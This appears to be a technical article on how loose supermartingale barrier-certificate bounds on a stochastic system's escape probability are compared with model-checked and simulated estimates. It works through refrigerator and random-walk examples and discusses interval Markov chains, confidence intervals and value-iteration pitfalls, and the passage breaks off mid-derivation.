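# How loose supermartingale bounds on escape probability are, compared with model-checked estimates

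## The two numbers: a certified bound and a computed escape probability

A supermartingale certificate is a function that proves an upper bound on the probability that a system subject to chance leaves the states its designers want it to stay in. Control engineers construct these functions for robots, vehicles and heating systems, and computer scientists do so for programs that draw random numbers. The bound covers the whole period of operation, and it can be obtained without following the system through that period. However, it is usually higher than the true probability, sometimes far higher. Probabilistic model checking and simulation estimate the true probability directly, so the gap between their estimate and the bound measures how loose the certificate is.

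The systems considered here move in steps. The state x_k at step k might be a temperature, or the position and speed of a robot. The next state is x_(k+1) = F(x_k, v_k), where F is a fixed rule and v_k is noise drawn independently at every step. The safe set contains the states the system is required to stay in, and the horizon N is the number of steps, possibly infinite, over which the requirement applies. The escape probability is the probability that the system leaves the safe set within the horizon. Steinhardt and Tedrake (2011), in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, count a trajectory as an escape even if it later returns, which is the convention throughout the field. The safety probability is one minus the escape probability. When the system could start anywhere in an initial set, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety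 of Stochastic Systems*, use the starting state with the highest escape probability.

A small example is a refrigerator full of milk whose owner checks the thermometer once an hour. Each reading is on target, slightly warm or too warm, and a reading of too warm means the milk has spoiled. The first two states form the safe set. Over the next hour, a refrigerator on target becomes slightly warm with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays on target. A slightly warm one returns to target with probability 0.8, stays slightly warm with probability 0.1 and becomes too warm with probability 0.1. The escape probability is the probability that a refrigerator starting on target becomes too warm within three hours.

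### The exact answer, worked out backwards

The way to get the exact answer is to begin at the end. Let V_k(x) be the probability of an escape between step k and the horizon, given that the system is in state x at step k. At the horizon no time remains, so

V_N(x) = 1 if x is unsafe, and 0 if x is safe.

At every earlier step,

V_k(x) = 1 if x is unsafe, and E[V_(k+1)(next state)] if x is safe,

where E stands for the expected value over the noise. The escape probability from a starting state x is V_0(x). Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, prove an equivalent recursion by sorting escapes according to the exact step at which they first happen and adding up the probabilities. They also show that the escape probability for an unlimited horizon is the limit of the finite ones as N grows.

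For the refrigerator the recursion takes a minute with a pencil:

| Hours left | On target | Slightly warm | Too warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.119 | 1 |

The risk is 2 per cent. The same kind of calculation applies to any finite number of states. Steinhardt and Tedrake note that it amounts to merging all the failed states into one that the system cannot leave, then raising the matrix of transition probabilities to a power.

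But temperature is continuous, so the recursion is no longer practical to compute exactly. V_k is now a function on infinitely many states, and each of its values is an integral over the noise. The first step back from the horizon often gives a familiar function, such as the tail of a bell curve. The second step requires integrating that tail against another bell curve, cut off at the edges of the safe set, and in general this integral has no closed formula. Laurenti and Lahijanian describe the exact calculation as generally intractable even for simple linear systems. The escape probability is still well defined, but it has to be approximated or bounded.

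### A certificate and its proof

The certificate gives a bound. For an unlimited horizon it is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
2. B(x) ≥ 1 for every x outside the safe set.
3. E[B(next state)] ≤ B(x) for every x in the safe set.

If such a B exists, the escape probability from x_0 is at most B(x_0), however long the system runs. In *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) treat this as the most basic rule of its kind and build on it to get certificates for more complicated requirements.

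The proof is short. Freeze the system at the moment it first leaves the safe set, and let M_k be the value of B at step k of the frozen system. Before an escape, condition 3 keeps M from rising in expectation; after an escape M no longer changes. A process that never rises in expectation is a supermartingale, and M is also non-negative by condition 1. The maximal inequality for non-negative supermartingales, which Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, cite under the name of Ville's inequality, limits the chance that such a process ever climbs to a level λ > 0:

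P(M_k ≥ λ for some k) ≤ M_0 / λ.

With λ = 1, the probability of an escape is at most M_0 = B(x_0), because by condition 2, M reaches 1 or more on every escape.

Kushner (1974), in *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability*, compares a supermartingale to a player's fortune in an unfair game, which makes the inequality easy to see. A player who starts with 5 dollars, never borrows and never finds a bet in her favour will reach 100 dollars with probability at most 5 per cent. If the probability were higher and she stopped on reaching 100 dollars, her average final fortune would exceed the 5 dollars she started with.

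The same argument also explains the slack. For any step N, the difference between B(x_0) and the probability of escape by step N is exactly the sum of three non-negative amounts: the expected decrease in M up to step N, the value of B on trajectories still inside the safe set (averaged over all trajectories), and the amount by which B exceeds 1 on those that have left. A certificate is tight when all three are small.

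A certified bound can be exact. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy point out that the escape probability for an unlimited horizon, as a function of the starting state, itself satisfies the conditions for a certificate. In their example, a gambler wins one unit with probability 0.51, loses one with probability 0.49, and stops for good at zero. If "safe" means holding fewer than 50 units, the exact probability of ever leaving the safe set from a stake of x is (1 − (49/51)^x) / (1 − (49/51)^50), and this formula is a valid certificate. For a stake of 10, it gives about 0.38. But this helps only someone who already knows the exact probability. In practice, an analyst fixes a template, which is a family of functions such as polynomials of degree four or neural networks of a certain size. A computer then searches that family for the function that gives the lowest bound, but even this bound may be loose.

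The idea goes back to *Stochastic stability and control* (1967), in which the control theorist Harold Kushner adapted Lyapunov functions, the energy-like quantities engineers use to prove that a system without noise settles down. Steinhardt and Tedrake remark that his work lacked a general algorithm for finding good functions. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) supplied one for systems with polynomial dynamics. Its method, sum-of-squares (SOS) programming, writes each condition as a sum of squared polynomials, which cannot be negative, and so turns the search into a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. The usual name in control theory, stochastic barrier function, comes from the paper's term "barrier certificate".

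### Finite horizons and the additive bound

Condition 3 is too strict for many systems, including the refrigerator. From either safe state, the milk has some chance of spoiling within two hours, so over an unlimited horizon it spoils with probability 1, and every valid certificate must start at 1 or above. Cosner and colleagues observe that robots have the same problem when the noise has no upper limit, as with a bell curve, because a large enough shock will eventually throw the system out of any bounded safe set. Steinhardt and Tedrake add that, for sufficiently smooth dynamics, no useful supermartingale exists unless the noise dies away near the system's intended resting point.

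The remedy is to limit the horizon and let B rise a little. Conditions 1 and 2 stay as they were, and condition 3 becomes

E[B(next state)] ≤ B(x) + β for every x in the safe set,

with a single constant β ≥ 0. Let η be the largest value of B on the initial set. The derivation hardly changes. Freeze the system on exit as before. The expected value of M begins at no more than η and gains at most β per step, so after N steps it is at most η + βN. Every trajectory that has escaped by then holds a value of at least 1, and the others hold at least 0, so the share of escaped trajectories cannot exceed the average:

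escape probability within N steps ≤ η + βN.

This is the additive bound. Kushner (1966), in *Finite time stochastic stability and the analysis of tracking systems*, gave finite-time bounds using a Lyapunov-like method. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, obtain the additive form as a special case of a theorem in Kushner's 1967 book. Steinhardt and Tedrake compare the reasoning to amortised analysis in computer science, which bounds a long run of operations by tracking a quantity that can only grow slowly.

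Laurenti and Lahijanian derive the bound in a way that allows direct comparison with the exact answer. They start the backward recursion from B instead of from the function that is 1 on unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. Since B is at least as large as that function everywhere, every later result is at least as large as the exact one. They then replace the expectation at each step, which varies from state to state, with the value of B plus the uniform allowance β, which gives V_k(x) ≤ B(x) + (N − k)β. On this reading, a barrier function is a crude way of solving the same recursion. It loses accuracy through the choice of B and by applying the largest expected rise in B found anywhere in the safe set to every safe state.

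The refrigerator example shows both losses. The simplest choice of B is 0 on the two safe states and 1 on the unsafe one. The largest expected rise is then 0.1, from the slightly warm state, so the bound for three hours is 0 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, fifteen times the true risk. Raising B on the slightly warm state to 0.1 makes the expected rise 0.01 from both safe states. It is 0.1 × 0.1 from the on-target state and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 from the slightly warm state. The bound falls to 0.03, and a little algebra shows that no other choice of values does better. So even with only three states and complete freedom in choosing B, the additive bound is 50% larger than the true 0.02. This is because a refrigerator that starts on target cannot spoil the milk in the first hour, but the bound adds 0.01 for every hour, including the first.

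### What model checking and simulation deliver

Probabilistic model checking automatically calculates such probabilities on a finite model, given its states, its transition probabilities and the event of interest. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy list the standard techniques, including linear programming and value iteration, which is essentially the backward recursion run by computer. A continuous system must first be replaced by a finite model. Laurenti and Lahijanian divide the safe set into cells to build an interval Markov chain, a finite model in which each transition probability is known only to lie in a range. They then run the recursion twice, once with the least favourable transition probabilities found in each cell and once with the most favourable, to get an upper and a lower bound on the escape probability. They prove that the upper bound converges to the true value as the grid is refined,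 and they find no such guarantee for barrier functions in general.

Simulation can estimate the escape probability without the finite model. We run the system many times on a computer, with fresh noise each time, and calculate the fraction of runs that leave the safe set. If milk spoils in 200 of 10,000 simulated refrigerators, the estimate is 0.02, with a sampling error that shrinks as we add runs. The method works for almost any system a computer can simulate, including those with far too many dimensions for a grid.

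These figures differ in kind as well as in size. A certified bound is a theorem that the model's escape probability is no higher than the stated number, but it doesn't show how much lower the probability might be. Model checking computes the probability numerically, with errors from rounding and from whatever the finite approximation leaves out. If the approximation comes with upper and lower limits, the result can be as rigorous as a certificate, and it bounds the probability from both sides. A simulated frequency is a statistical estimate that is likely to be close but may be too high or too low. A certified bound is therefore expected to be above a simulated frequency, but if it is below the lower limit from a sound grid calculation, there has been a mistake. All three figures can be wrong about the real refrigerator if the model misdescribes it.

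### Why anyone accepts the looser number

A certificate is attractive because its conditions don't involve time. Each condition concerns one state and, at most, the next step. If the conditions hold at every state, the bound holds for the whole horizon. Kushner stressed in 1974 that a purely local estimate yields a global result. Prajna and colleagues promoted their method as one that doesn't require explicitly computing the states the system can reach. In *StochasticBarrier.jl*, a software toolbox for finding barrier functions, Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) cite as a key advantage that the user doesn't have to propagate uncertainty through time.

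How much time and memory this saves depends on the horizon and the number of dimensions. One of Steinhardt and Tedrake's test cases is a pendulum balanced upright, which must stay within 30 degrees of vertical for an hour. At a hundredth of a second per step, the backward recursion would have to sweep the whole state space 360,000 times, whereas the additive bound needs one function and one multiplication. The recursion also needs memory for every cell in a grid, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. Steinhardt and Tedrake reported in 2011 that a recent grid-based method reached its limit at around five to eight dimensions, and that they could solve a similar problem in ten.

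This advantage is limited. Laurenti and Lahijanian point out that the number of terms in an SOS polynomial also grows rapidly with dimension, and that checking a neural network at every state also takes exponential computation. In every case, though, finding a certificate is separate from checking it, so a function that passes the check is valid however it was found. Abate, Edwards and colleagues train a neural network on sampled states, with no guarantee that the result is valid, and then use a solver that either confirms the conditions for every state or returns a state where they fail.

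If a food inspector allowed a risk of 2.5 per cent over three hours, the refrigerator would comply, because its risk is 2 per cent. But its owner could not prove this with the best additive bound, which is 3 per cent. Anyone who has to show that a risk is below a limit can face the same problem, and they cannot tell from the failed proof whether the system is too dangerous or the bound is too loose.

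## Getting a reference value worth comparing against

The refrigerator's owner also needs a reference value, which is the true risk or a close enough approximation of it. The looseness ratio is the certified escape bound divided by the reference value. The refrigerator's additive bound is 3 per cent and its true risk is 2 per cent, so its ratio is 1.5. Any error in the reference value causes an error in the ratio. The four main ways to get a reference value are a closed formula, exact model checking of a finite model, an interval Markov chain built from a grid, and simulation. The more accurate methods generally work for fewer systems.

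### Formulas and finite models

Few systems have a closed formula for the escape probability, but where one exists, as it does for the gambler who stops at zero or 50 units, it is the best choice. It has no sampling error, it works for probabilities of any size, and a new starting state takes only one more line of arithmetic. It is also a good test of software, because a tool that gets this value wrong should not be trusted on systems without a formula.

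Exact model checking suits systems that are finite to begin with, such as communication protocols. The software has to hold every state in memory, and the manual of PRISM, a widely used model checker, puts the limit on a typical PC at between 10 million and 100 million states. If the horizon is finite, the backward recursion ends after N sweeps and leaves only rounding errors. For an unlimited horizon, the escape probabilities solve a system of linear equations, which the software can solve in exact fractions on small models. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes one way to do this. Storm finds an approximate solution, looks for simple fractions close to it, and checks whether they satisfy the equations exactly. If they don't, it tries again with more digits.

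### A grid with limits on both sides

To see how a grid handles a continuous system, suppose the refrigerator's temperature can be any real number. Milk spoils above 7 degrees, cold does no harm, and the temperature an hour from now follows a normal distribution centred on the current temperature, with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The interval method that Laurenti and Lahijanian analyse works as follows.

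1. Partition the safe set into cells, and treat the unsafe states as one more region. A very coarse partition has three cells: below 6 degrees, 6 to 6.5, and 6.5 to 7.
2. For each cell and each region, find the smallest and largest probability of moving from a point in the cell to that region in one step. Milk at 6 degrees exceeds 7 an hour later with probability 0.023, and milk at 6.5 degrees with probability 0.159. The range for that cell is therefore 0.023 to 0.159.
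3. Run the backward recursion with the distribution within each cell's ranges that makes escape most likely (the worst run), then with the one that makes it least likely (the best run).

Finding the worst distribution is a small linear program. If γ_j is the escape probability already computed for region j, we choose probabilities t_j that maximise the sum of γ_j t_j, with each t_j inside its range and all of them adding up to 1. Sorting the regions by γ_j avoids the need for a general-purpose solver. Each region first gets its minimum probability. The remaining probability then goes to the regions in descending order of γ_j, and each region reaches its maximum before the next receives any more. The best-case run uses its own values of γ_j and fills the regions in ascending order.

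The table does this for milk between 6 and 6.5 degrees with two hours left. Its risks are the ones with one hour left, and its shares are the probabilities the sorting rule assigns.

| Region after one hour | Range of probability | Risk, worst run | Share, worst run | Risk, best run | Share, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 7° | 0.023–0.159 | 1 | 0.159 | 1 | 0.023 |
| 6.5° to 7° | 0.136–0.341 | 0.5 | 0.341 | 0.159 | 0.136 |
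| 6° to 6.5° | 0.341–0.383 | 0.159 | 0.341 | 0.023 | 0.341 |
| Below 6° | 0.159–0.5 | 0.023 | 0.159 | 0 | 0.5 |

Multiplying each risk by its share and adding the results gives an upper limit of 0.387 and a lower limit of 0.052. The true two-hour risk is about 0.09 for milk at 6 degrees and 0.29 for milk at 6.5, so the limits are correct but wide. More than half the width is a real difference in risk between the two ends of the cell. The rest arises because the worst run assumes the milk, after an hour, is at the most dangerous temperature in whichever cell it has reached, and the best run assumes it is at the safest.

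Narrower cells reduce both effects. The convergence theorem that Laurenti and Lahijanian prove for the upper limit holds uniformly over starting states. It assumes that the safe set is a box cut into equal cells and that transition probabilities are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that moving the state a distance d changes any of them by at most L × d for some constant L. The proof follows the error backwards through time. With cells of width δ, each step adds at most Lδ, so N steps add at most NLδ. To get the error below ε on a box with sides of length l in n dimensions, it is enough to have about

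(l N L / ε)^n cells.

The proof bounds a sum over all the cells by the constant for a single cell without justification, so it is safer to use this formula to judge how fast the number of cells grows than to choose that number. With l and L both equal to 1, ten steps and an error of 0.01, the formula gives a thousand cells in one dimension, a million in two and a billion in three. Laurenti and Lahijanian call the rate conservative and recommend computing both limits to see the actual error. On the random walk in the next section, for example, making the cells five times narrower cuts the upper limit from 0.249 to 0.025.

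Memory can run out sooner than you would expect from the number of cells. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024) point out in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* that a standard implementation stores a range for every pair of cells, so its memory grows with the square of the number of cells. A million cells would need a trillion ranges. The package *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) speeds up the recursion by sorting on a graphics processor, but this does not slow the growth with dimension.

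Convergence also depends on how the software finds the ranges. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026), in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, warn that a finer grid can give worse limits. They prove convergence when the set of distributions allowed from each cell shrinks to a single one as the cells shrink. Interval models with the tightest possible ranges converge, and such ranges are available for some systems, including some with additive bell-curve noise. For general nonlinear systems, most methods work from an estimate of all the states a cell can reach in one step, and interval models built that way have no such guarantee. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) gives an example from a related class of models, in which cutting a variable's range into three intervals instead of two raises the upper limit from 1/2 to 3/4. The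 new division dropped one of the old cut points, and the paper suggests that keeping them all might prevent this. It therefore seems sensible to refine a grid by splitting the existing cells rather than drawing new ones.

If the system's equations are unknown, the tool *DARSY* (2026) can estimate the ranges from samples. It divides the permitted chance of error among all the ranges, so they all hold at once with a stated confidence. The limits on the escape probability then hold with that confidence too.

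### Simulation and its confidence limits

When no grid is fine enough, the fallback is simulation. Each run either escapes or doesn't, so the number of escapes follows a binomial distribution, for which Clopper and Pearson gave an exact confidence interval. The upper limit of the 95 per cent interval is the escape probability at which the observed number of escapes or fewer would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and the lower limit is defined the same way for the observed number or more. If 200 out of 10,000 simulated refrigerators spoil, the interval runs from about 1.7 to 2.3 per cent, which would be enough to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the refrigerator meets the inspector's limit of 2.5 per cent.

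Many tools use less reliable methods. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) surveyed them and found that intervals based on the normal approximation miss the true value more often than they should. The textbook version fails when no run escapes, because the estimated variance is then zero. The interval has no width, and the system appears perfectly safe.

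If the escape probability is p, then n independent runs all stay safe with probability (1 − p)^n. When no run escapes, setting this equal to 0.05 gives the exact 95 per cent upper limit on p, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n. So 100,000 runs without an escape support an upper limit of about 0.00003 at that confidence, and nothing lower. A two-sided interval, which reserves half of the 5 per cent for errors in the other direction, has an upper limit of about 3.7/n.

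The choice of method can greatly change the number of runs needed. The Okamoto bound, which Budde and colleagues find is widely used, is sound but doesn't adjust for how small the probability is. It needs about two billion runs to guarantee an error of at most 0.00003 at 95 per cent confidence. Budde and colleagues also note that simulating until the interval looks narrow enough makes even the exact interval unsound, because the estimate and the apparent precision are correlated. The number of runs has to be fixed in advance, or the method has to allow for repeated checks of the interval.

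Plain simulation is impractical for a small escape probability p, because an estimate with a standard error of 10 per cent of the true value takes about 100/p runs, or 100 million for a one-in-a-million escape. The two main types of rare-event method, importance sampling and splitting, need fewer runs. Importance sampling simulates an altered system in which escapes are common, for example by pushing the noise towards the boundary, and weights each run by how likely it is in the original system relative to the altered one. Splitting sets intermediate levels on the way to the boundary and, whenever a run reaches the next level, starts many copies of it from there. If a run gets from each of five levels to the next with probability 0.1, a few thousand runs per level can estimate a probability of 0.00001.

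Both methods can give wrong estimates without any obvious sign. If importance sampling rarely visits the most likely route to escape, its estimate will usually be too low and its apparent error too small. The binomial interval doesn't apply to either method, so it helps to test the set-up first on a version of the system with a known answer. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) reports on a friendly competition between tools, which had a separate category for rare events with ten benchmark problems.

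### How comparisons go wrong

The ratio of a sound bound to a credible reference value can still be misleading if the two measure different quantities, or if the reference value is less accurate than it appears.

| Mistake | Effect on the looseness ratio | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Bound for the worst starting state, reference averaged over starting states | Too high | The ratio falls when both use a single starting state |
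| Bound covers a longer horizon than the reference | Too high | The ratio falls as the reference's horizon grows |
| Upper limit from a coarse grid treated as the truth | Too low, sometimes below 1 | The ratio rises as the grid becomes finer |
| Continuous-time system checked only at intervals | Too high | The reference rises when the time step is halved |
| Value iteration stopped too early | Too high | The reference rises when the tolerance is tightened |

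The three-state refrigerator shows how much the starting state matters. If it may start either on target or slightly warm, the best additive bound for three hours is 0.13. The worst-case risk is 0.119, from the slightly warm state, so the bound is 9 per cent too high. Averaging the two risks gives 0.07, which makes the same bound look nearly twice as high as the risk. This mistake is easy to make in PRISM, which gives all permitted starting states equal weight when it computes the probabilities of being in each state at a given time, unless the user says otherwise. In *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023) run the model checker from every starting state of their finite model and store the results in a table, where readers can look up the worst case.

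A mismatch of horizons can distort the comparison more. For the refrigerator, a perfect certificate for an unlimited horizon gives 1, which looks 50 times too high when compared with the three-hour risk of 0.02. Even an error of one step matters, because using the two-hour risk of 0.01 instead of the three-hour risk doubles the ratio.

A coarse grid causes the opposite error. For milk that starts no warmer than 6.5 degrees, the true two-hour risk is 0.29, but the grid's upper limit is 0.387. A valid certificate of 0.35 would have a ratio of 0.9 against that limit, which wrongly suggests that the certificate is below the true risk. Another shortcut is to use the centre of each cell to represent the whole cell. This conveniently produces an ordinary Markov chain, but the answer may be too high or too low. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures*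 (2026) warns that the approximation is poor when transition probabilities vary a lot within a cell. In the refrigerator's middle cell, the one-hour risk is 0.067 at the centre but ranges from 0.023 to 0.159.

When the certificate covers a continuous-time system, a simulation that checks the state only at fixed intervals misses any trajectory that leaves the safe set and returns between checks. For Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk, the probability of crossing a level during an hour is exactly twice the probability of being above it at the end. A bound equal to the true continuous-time probability would therefore be twice the estimate from a simulation that checked only at the end of the hour. If the requirement concerns only hourly readings, checking hourly isn't an error, but the certificate should then cover hourly readings too.

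### When value iteration stops too early

Early stopping is a problem for unlimited horizons, where the recursion has no last step. The usual software starts from zero, repeats the sweep, and stops when the values barely change, which can happen far from the answer. For example, suppose that in any second a pump breaks with probability 0.0000003 and reaches retirement with probability 0.0000001. It eventually breaks with probability 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. The first sweep moves the estimate from 0 to 0.0000003. A tool that stops when the change is below one in a million would stop there, and a certificate that gave exactly 0.75 would look 2.5 million times too high.

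This also happens with established tools. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, ran PRISM and Storm on a small model whose answer is also 0.75. With the tolerance set to one in a million, both returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times the tolerance. PRISM's default test uses the relative change instead, but Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, notes that neither kind of test guarantees the accuracy its tolerance suggests. He credits Haddad and Monmege with demonstrating the flaw in 2014.

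Interval iteration, proposed by Haddad and Monmege, fixes it by running a second sequence from above. The software searches the model's graph for states from which escape is impossible and sets them to 0, then starts every other state at 1. The true probability always lies between the two sequences, and the software stops when they are close enough. This gave the right answer on Quatmann and Katoen's model after about 300,000 iterations, but would take about 33 million for the pump.

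Quatmann and Katoen's own method, sound value iteration, often needs fewer. After k sweeps, let r_s be the probability that a run from state s has already escaped, and u_s the probability that it is still undecided. The ratio r_s / (1 − u_s) is then the share of decided runs that ended in escape. If m is the smallest such share over all undecided states and M the largest, the escape probability from a starting state s lies between

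r_s + u_s m and r_s + u_s M.

The pump has only one undecided state, so m and M are equal, and a single sweep gives 0.0000003 / 0.0000004 = 0.75 exactly. The method was on average about 20 per cent faster on Quatmann and Katoen's benchmarks. Storm offers both methods, and PRISM offers interval iteration, but the user has to switch it on.

Rounding is a smaller danger, but a sound stopping rule doesn't remove it. Hartmanns built a model with an escape probability of 1/2 + 10^-18, which standard computer arithmetic rounds to 1/2. Tools then wrongly reported that the probability was at most 1/2, in some cases even with interval iteration. He fixes this by rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. For very small risks it also helps to compute the escape probability directly, because a safety probability of 1 − 10^-17 rounds to exactly 1, and subtracting that from 1 gives an escape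 probability of 0.

### Reporting a lower and an upper limit

Most of these errors are easier to spot if the reference value is given as a lower and an upper limit. Dividing the certified bound by the upper limit gives the smallest looseness ratio consistent with the evidence, and dividing it by the lower limit gives the largest. On the three-cell grid, a certificate of 0.40 for milk starting between 6 and 6.5 degrees would have a ratio between 1.03 and 7.7. The true ratio is about 1.4, but a finer grid is needed to find that.

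The two limits can come from different methods. A simulation from any one permitted starting state gives a statistical lower limit on the worst-case escape probability, which may be higher than the lower limit from a coarse grid. If no run escapes, the lower limit is zero and the ratio has no known maximum. With 100,000 runs and no escapes, a certified bound of 0.01 is at least about 300 times too high, at 95 per cent confidence, and possibly far more. Limits are also useful when a calculation fails to finish. The limits computed by the tool in *Symbolic Abstraction Refinement* (2026) are valid at every iteration, so it reports the interval it has reached if progress stalls.

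## One comparison worked through: a random walk in an interval

This section compares the methods on Laurenti and Lahijanian's test case, a random walk on a line, which is simple enough that most of the figures can be checked by hand. At each step the position x changes by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The walk may start anywhere between −0.25 and 0.25, the safe set is the interval from −1 to 1, and the horizon is 10 steps.

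Escape is most likely from either end of the starting interval. A walk that starts at 0.25 has to travel 0.75 to escape, which is 7.5 times the standard deviation of one step. Over 10 steps, the standard deviation of the position grows to 0.1 × √10, or about 0.316, so escape is unlikely but not extremely rare.

Laurenti and Lahijanian give the true safety probability as 0.9884, so the reference value for the escape probability is 0.0116. Two hand calculations show that this is plausible. The walk is above 1 after 10 steps with probability 0.0089, and every walk that ends there has escaped, so the escape probability is at least 0.0089. By symmetry, a walk that has crossed 1 is at least as likely to finish above 1 as below it, so crossing is at most twice as likely as finishing above 1, with a probability of no more than 0.0177. Adding the very small probability of escape at −1 gives an upper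 bound of 0.0178.

### The published bounds

The table converts each published safety bound into an escape bound and divides it by 0.0116.

| Method | Certified safety probability | Escape bound | Looseness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 86 |
| Polynomial, degree 4 | 0.8275 | 0.1725 | 14.9 |
| Polynomial, degree 8 | 0.8379 | 0.1621 | 14.0 |
| Polynomial, degrees 12 and 16 | 0.8386 | 0.1614 | 13.9 |
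| Neural network | 0.802 | 0.198 | 17.1 |
| Indicator function | 0 | 1 | 86 |
| Interval Markov chain, cells of 0.1 | 0.751 | 0.249 | 21.5 |
| Interval Markov chain, cells of 0.02 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 2.2 |
| True value | 0.9884 | 0.0116 | 1 |

The polynomials come from SOS programming, by the method of Santoyo and colleagues. The neural network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) introduced its method, adapting techniques for training robust networks. All of these barriers use the additive bound η + βN. For the coarser grid, Laurenti and Lahijanian also give a safety probability of 0.756 in a figure caption, which would lower that grid's ratio from 21.5 to 21.

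The indicator function, which is 0 inside the safe set and 1 outside, gives a useless bound because β has to cover the worst safe state. Most walks never come near the edge, but a walk on the edge leaves with probability 0.5 at the next step. So β is 0.5, and the additive bound after 10 steps is 5, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1.

The better barriers look tighter than they are when their results are read as safety probabilities, because almost all of each probability comes from walks that were never in danger. The best polynomial certifies a safety probability of 0.84 when the true value is 0.99, a shortfall of about 15 per cent. But of a thousand walks from the worst starting point, about 12 escape, while the certificate shows only that the average is at most 161. The walk would meet a requirement that the escape probability be at most 5 per cent with a factor of four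 to spare, but no barrier in the table could prove it.

The distortion gets worse as systems get safer. If a system's true safety probability is 0.9999, a certified value of 0.99 is only 1 per cent too low, but the escape bound is 100 times the true value. The looseness ratio captures this, but calculating it precisely requires an accurate reference value. With only the hand-calculated limits of 0.0089 and 0.0178, the best polynomial's ratio could be from 9 to 18.

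The two grids differ more than the polynomials of degree 4 and above do. The coarse grid has 20 cells, each as wide as the standard deviation of a step. In the cell next to the edge, the probability of escaping at the next step ranges from 0.16 at the inner end to 0.5 at the outer end, and the upper limit is always calculated from the worse end. The starting point 0.25 also shares its cell with 0.3, where the true risk over 10 steps is about 0.018. In the finer grid, with cells 0.02 wide, the one-step risk in the outermost cell ranges only from 0.42 to 0.5. On a line the extra cells add very little computation, so this example favours grids.

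### Better polynomials by hand

An additive bound loses accuracy through the choice of B and through the single constant β. For this walk, we can calculate each loss by hand. The certificates below are not from Laurenti and Lahijanian's paper.

The simplest good choice is B = x². It is never negative, and it is at least 1 outside the safe set. Because the noise v has mean zero and variance 0.01,

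E[(x + v)²] = x² + 0.01,

so the expected rise is exactly 0.01 from every state. The largest starting value is 0.25² = 0.0625. The escape probability is therefore at most

0.0625 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.1625.

This bound is tighter than the published results for degrees 2 and 4, although both templates include x². It comes within 0.0004 of the degree-8 result. The solver's search conditions also allow x². SOS programming uses polynomials called multipliers to restrict each condition to the relevant interval, and for x² these are easy to find. For example, to show that B is at least 1 outside the safe set, the solver needs a multiplier m that makes x² − 1 − m(x² − 1) a sum of squares, and m = 1 works because it makes the expression zero.

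In fact, no polynomial of degree 4 or lower gives a better additive bound. Averaging a barrier with its mirror image doesn't raise η or β, so it is enough to consider B = c + ax² + bx⁴. Since B can't be negative at the centre or far from it, c and b are at least 0. Since B is at least 1 at the edge, c + a + b is at least 1. The value of B at 0.25 plus ten times its expected rise at the edge comes to

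c + 0.1625a + 0.607b,

and the additive bound can't be lower than this. The cheapest way to make the three coefficients add up to 1 is to put everything on a, which gives x². So the degree-4 search missed the best available bound by 0.01, and the degree-2 search missed it by more than 0.8.

One possible cause is that Santoyo and colleagues minimise η + β instead of η + βN, a shortcut they describe as a heuristic that works reliably in practice. Here the heuristic prefers x⁴, with η + β = 0.0039 + 0.0603 = 0.0642, to x², with a sum of 0.0725, even though x⁴ gives a worse bound over 10 steps, 0.607. This can't fully explain the degree-4 result, because the published bound is much lower than 0.607. It also doesn't explain the degree-2 result, because x² is the best quadratic by either measure. For degree 2, numerical trouble in the solver or a stricter encoding of the conditions seems more likely.

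The search can succeed on a very similar problem. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, study a walk with the same noise and safe set, starting within 0.1 of the centre and running for 20 steps. Their degree-4 search gives an additive bound of 0.21. Calculating by hand with x² gives the same bound, 0.01 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.21, and the argument about coefficients again rules out anything lower at degree 4. The poor degree-4 result on the 10-step walk is therefore not due to a general weakness of SOS programming on such problems.

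### A barrier with a flat bottom

A barrier outside the polynomial template can do a little better. The function x² gives the walk a value of 0.0625 at the start, when it is still far from the edge. A barrier that is zero around the centre and rises only beyond some distance a would start lower:

B(x) = ((|x| − a) / (1 − a))² if |x| > a, and 0 otherwise.

Dividing by 1 − a keeps the barrier at 1 on the edge, but it also makes the curve steeper. Beyond a, the expected rise is at most 0.01/(1 − a)². This would be exactly the rise of a full parabola centred on a, and flattening part of that parabola can only lower the expected value after a step. From the flat part the expected rise is smaller, at most about half as much. The additive bound is therefore

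((0.25 − a)² + 0.1) / (1 − a)².

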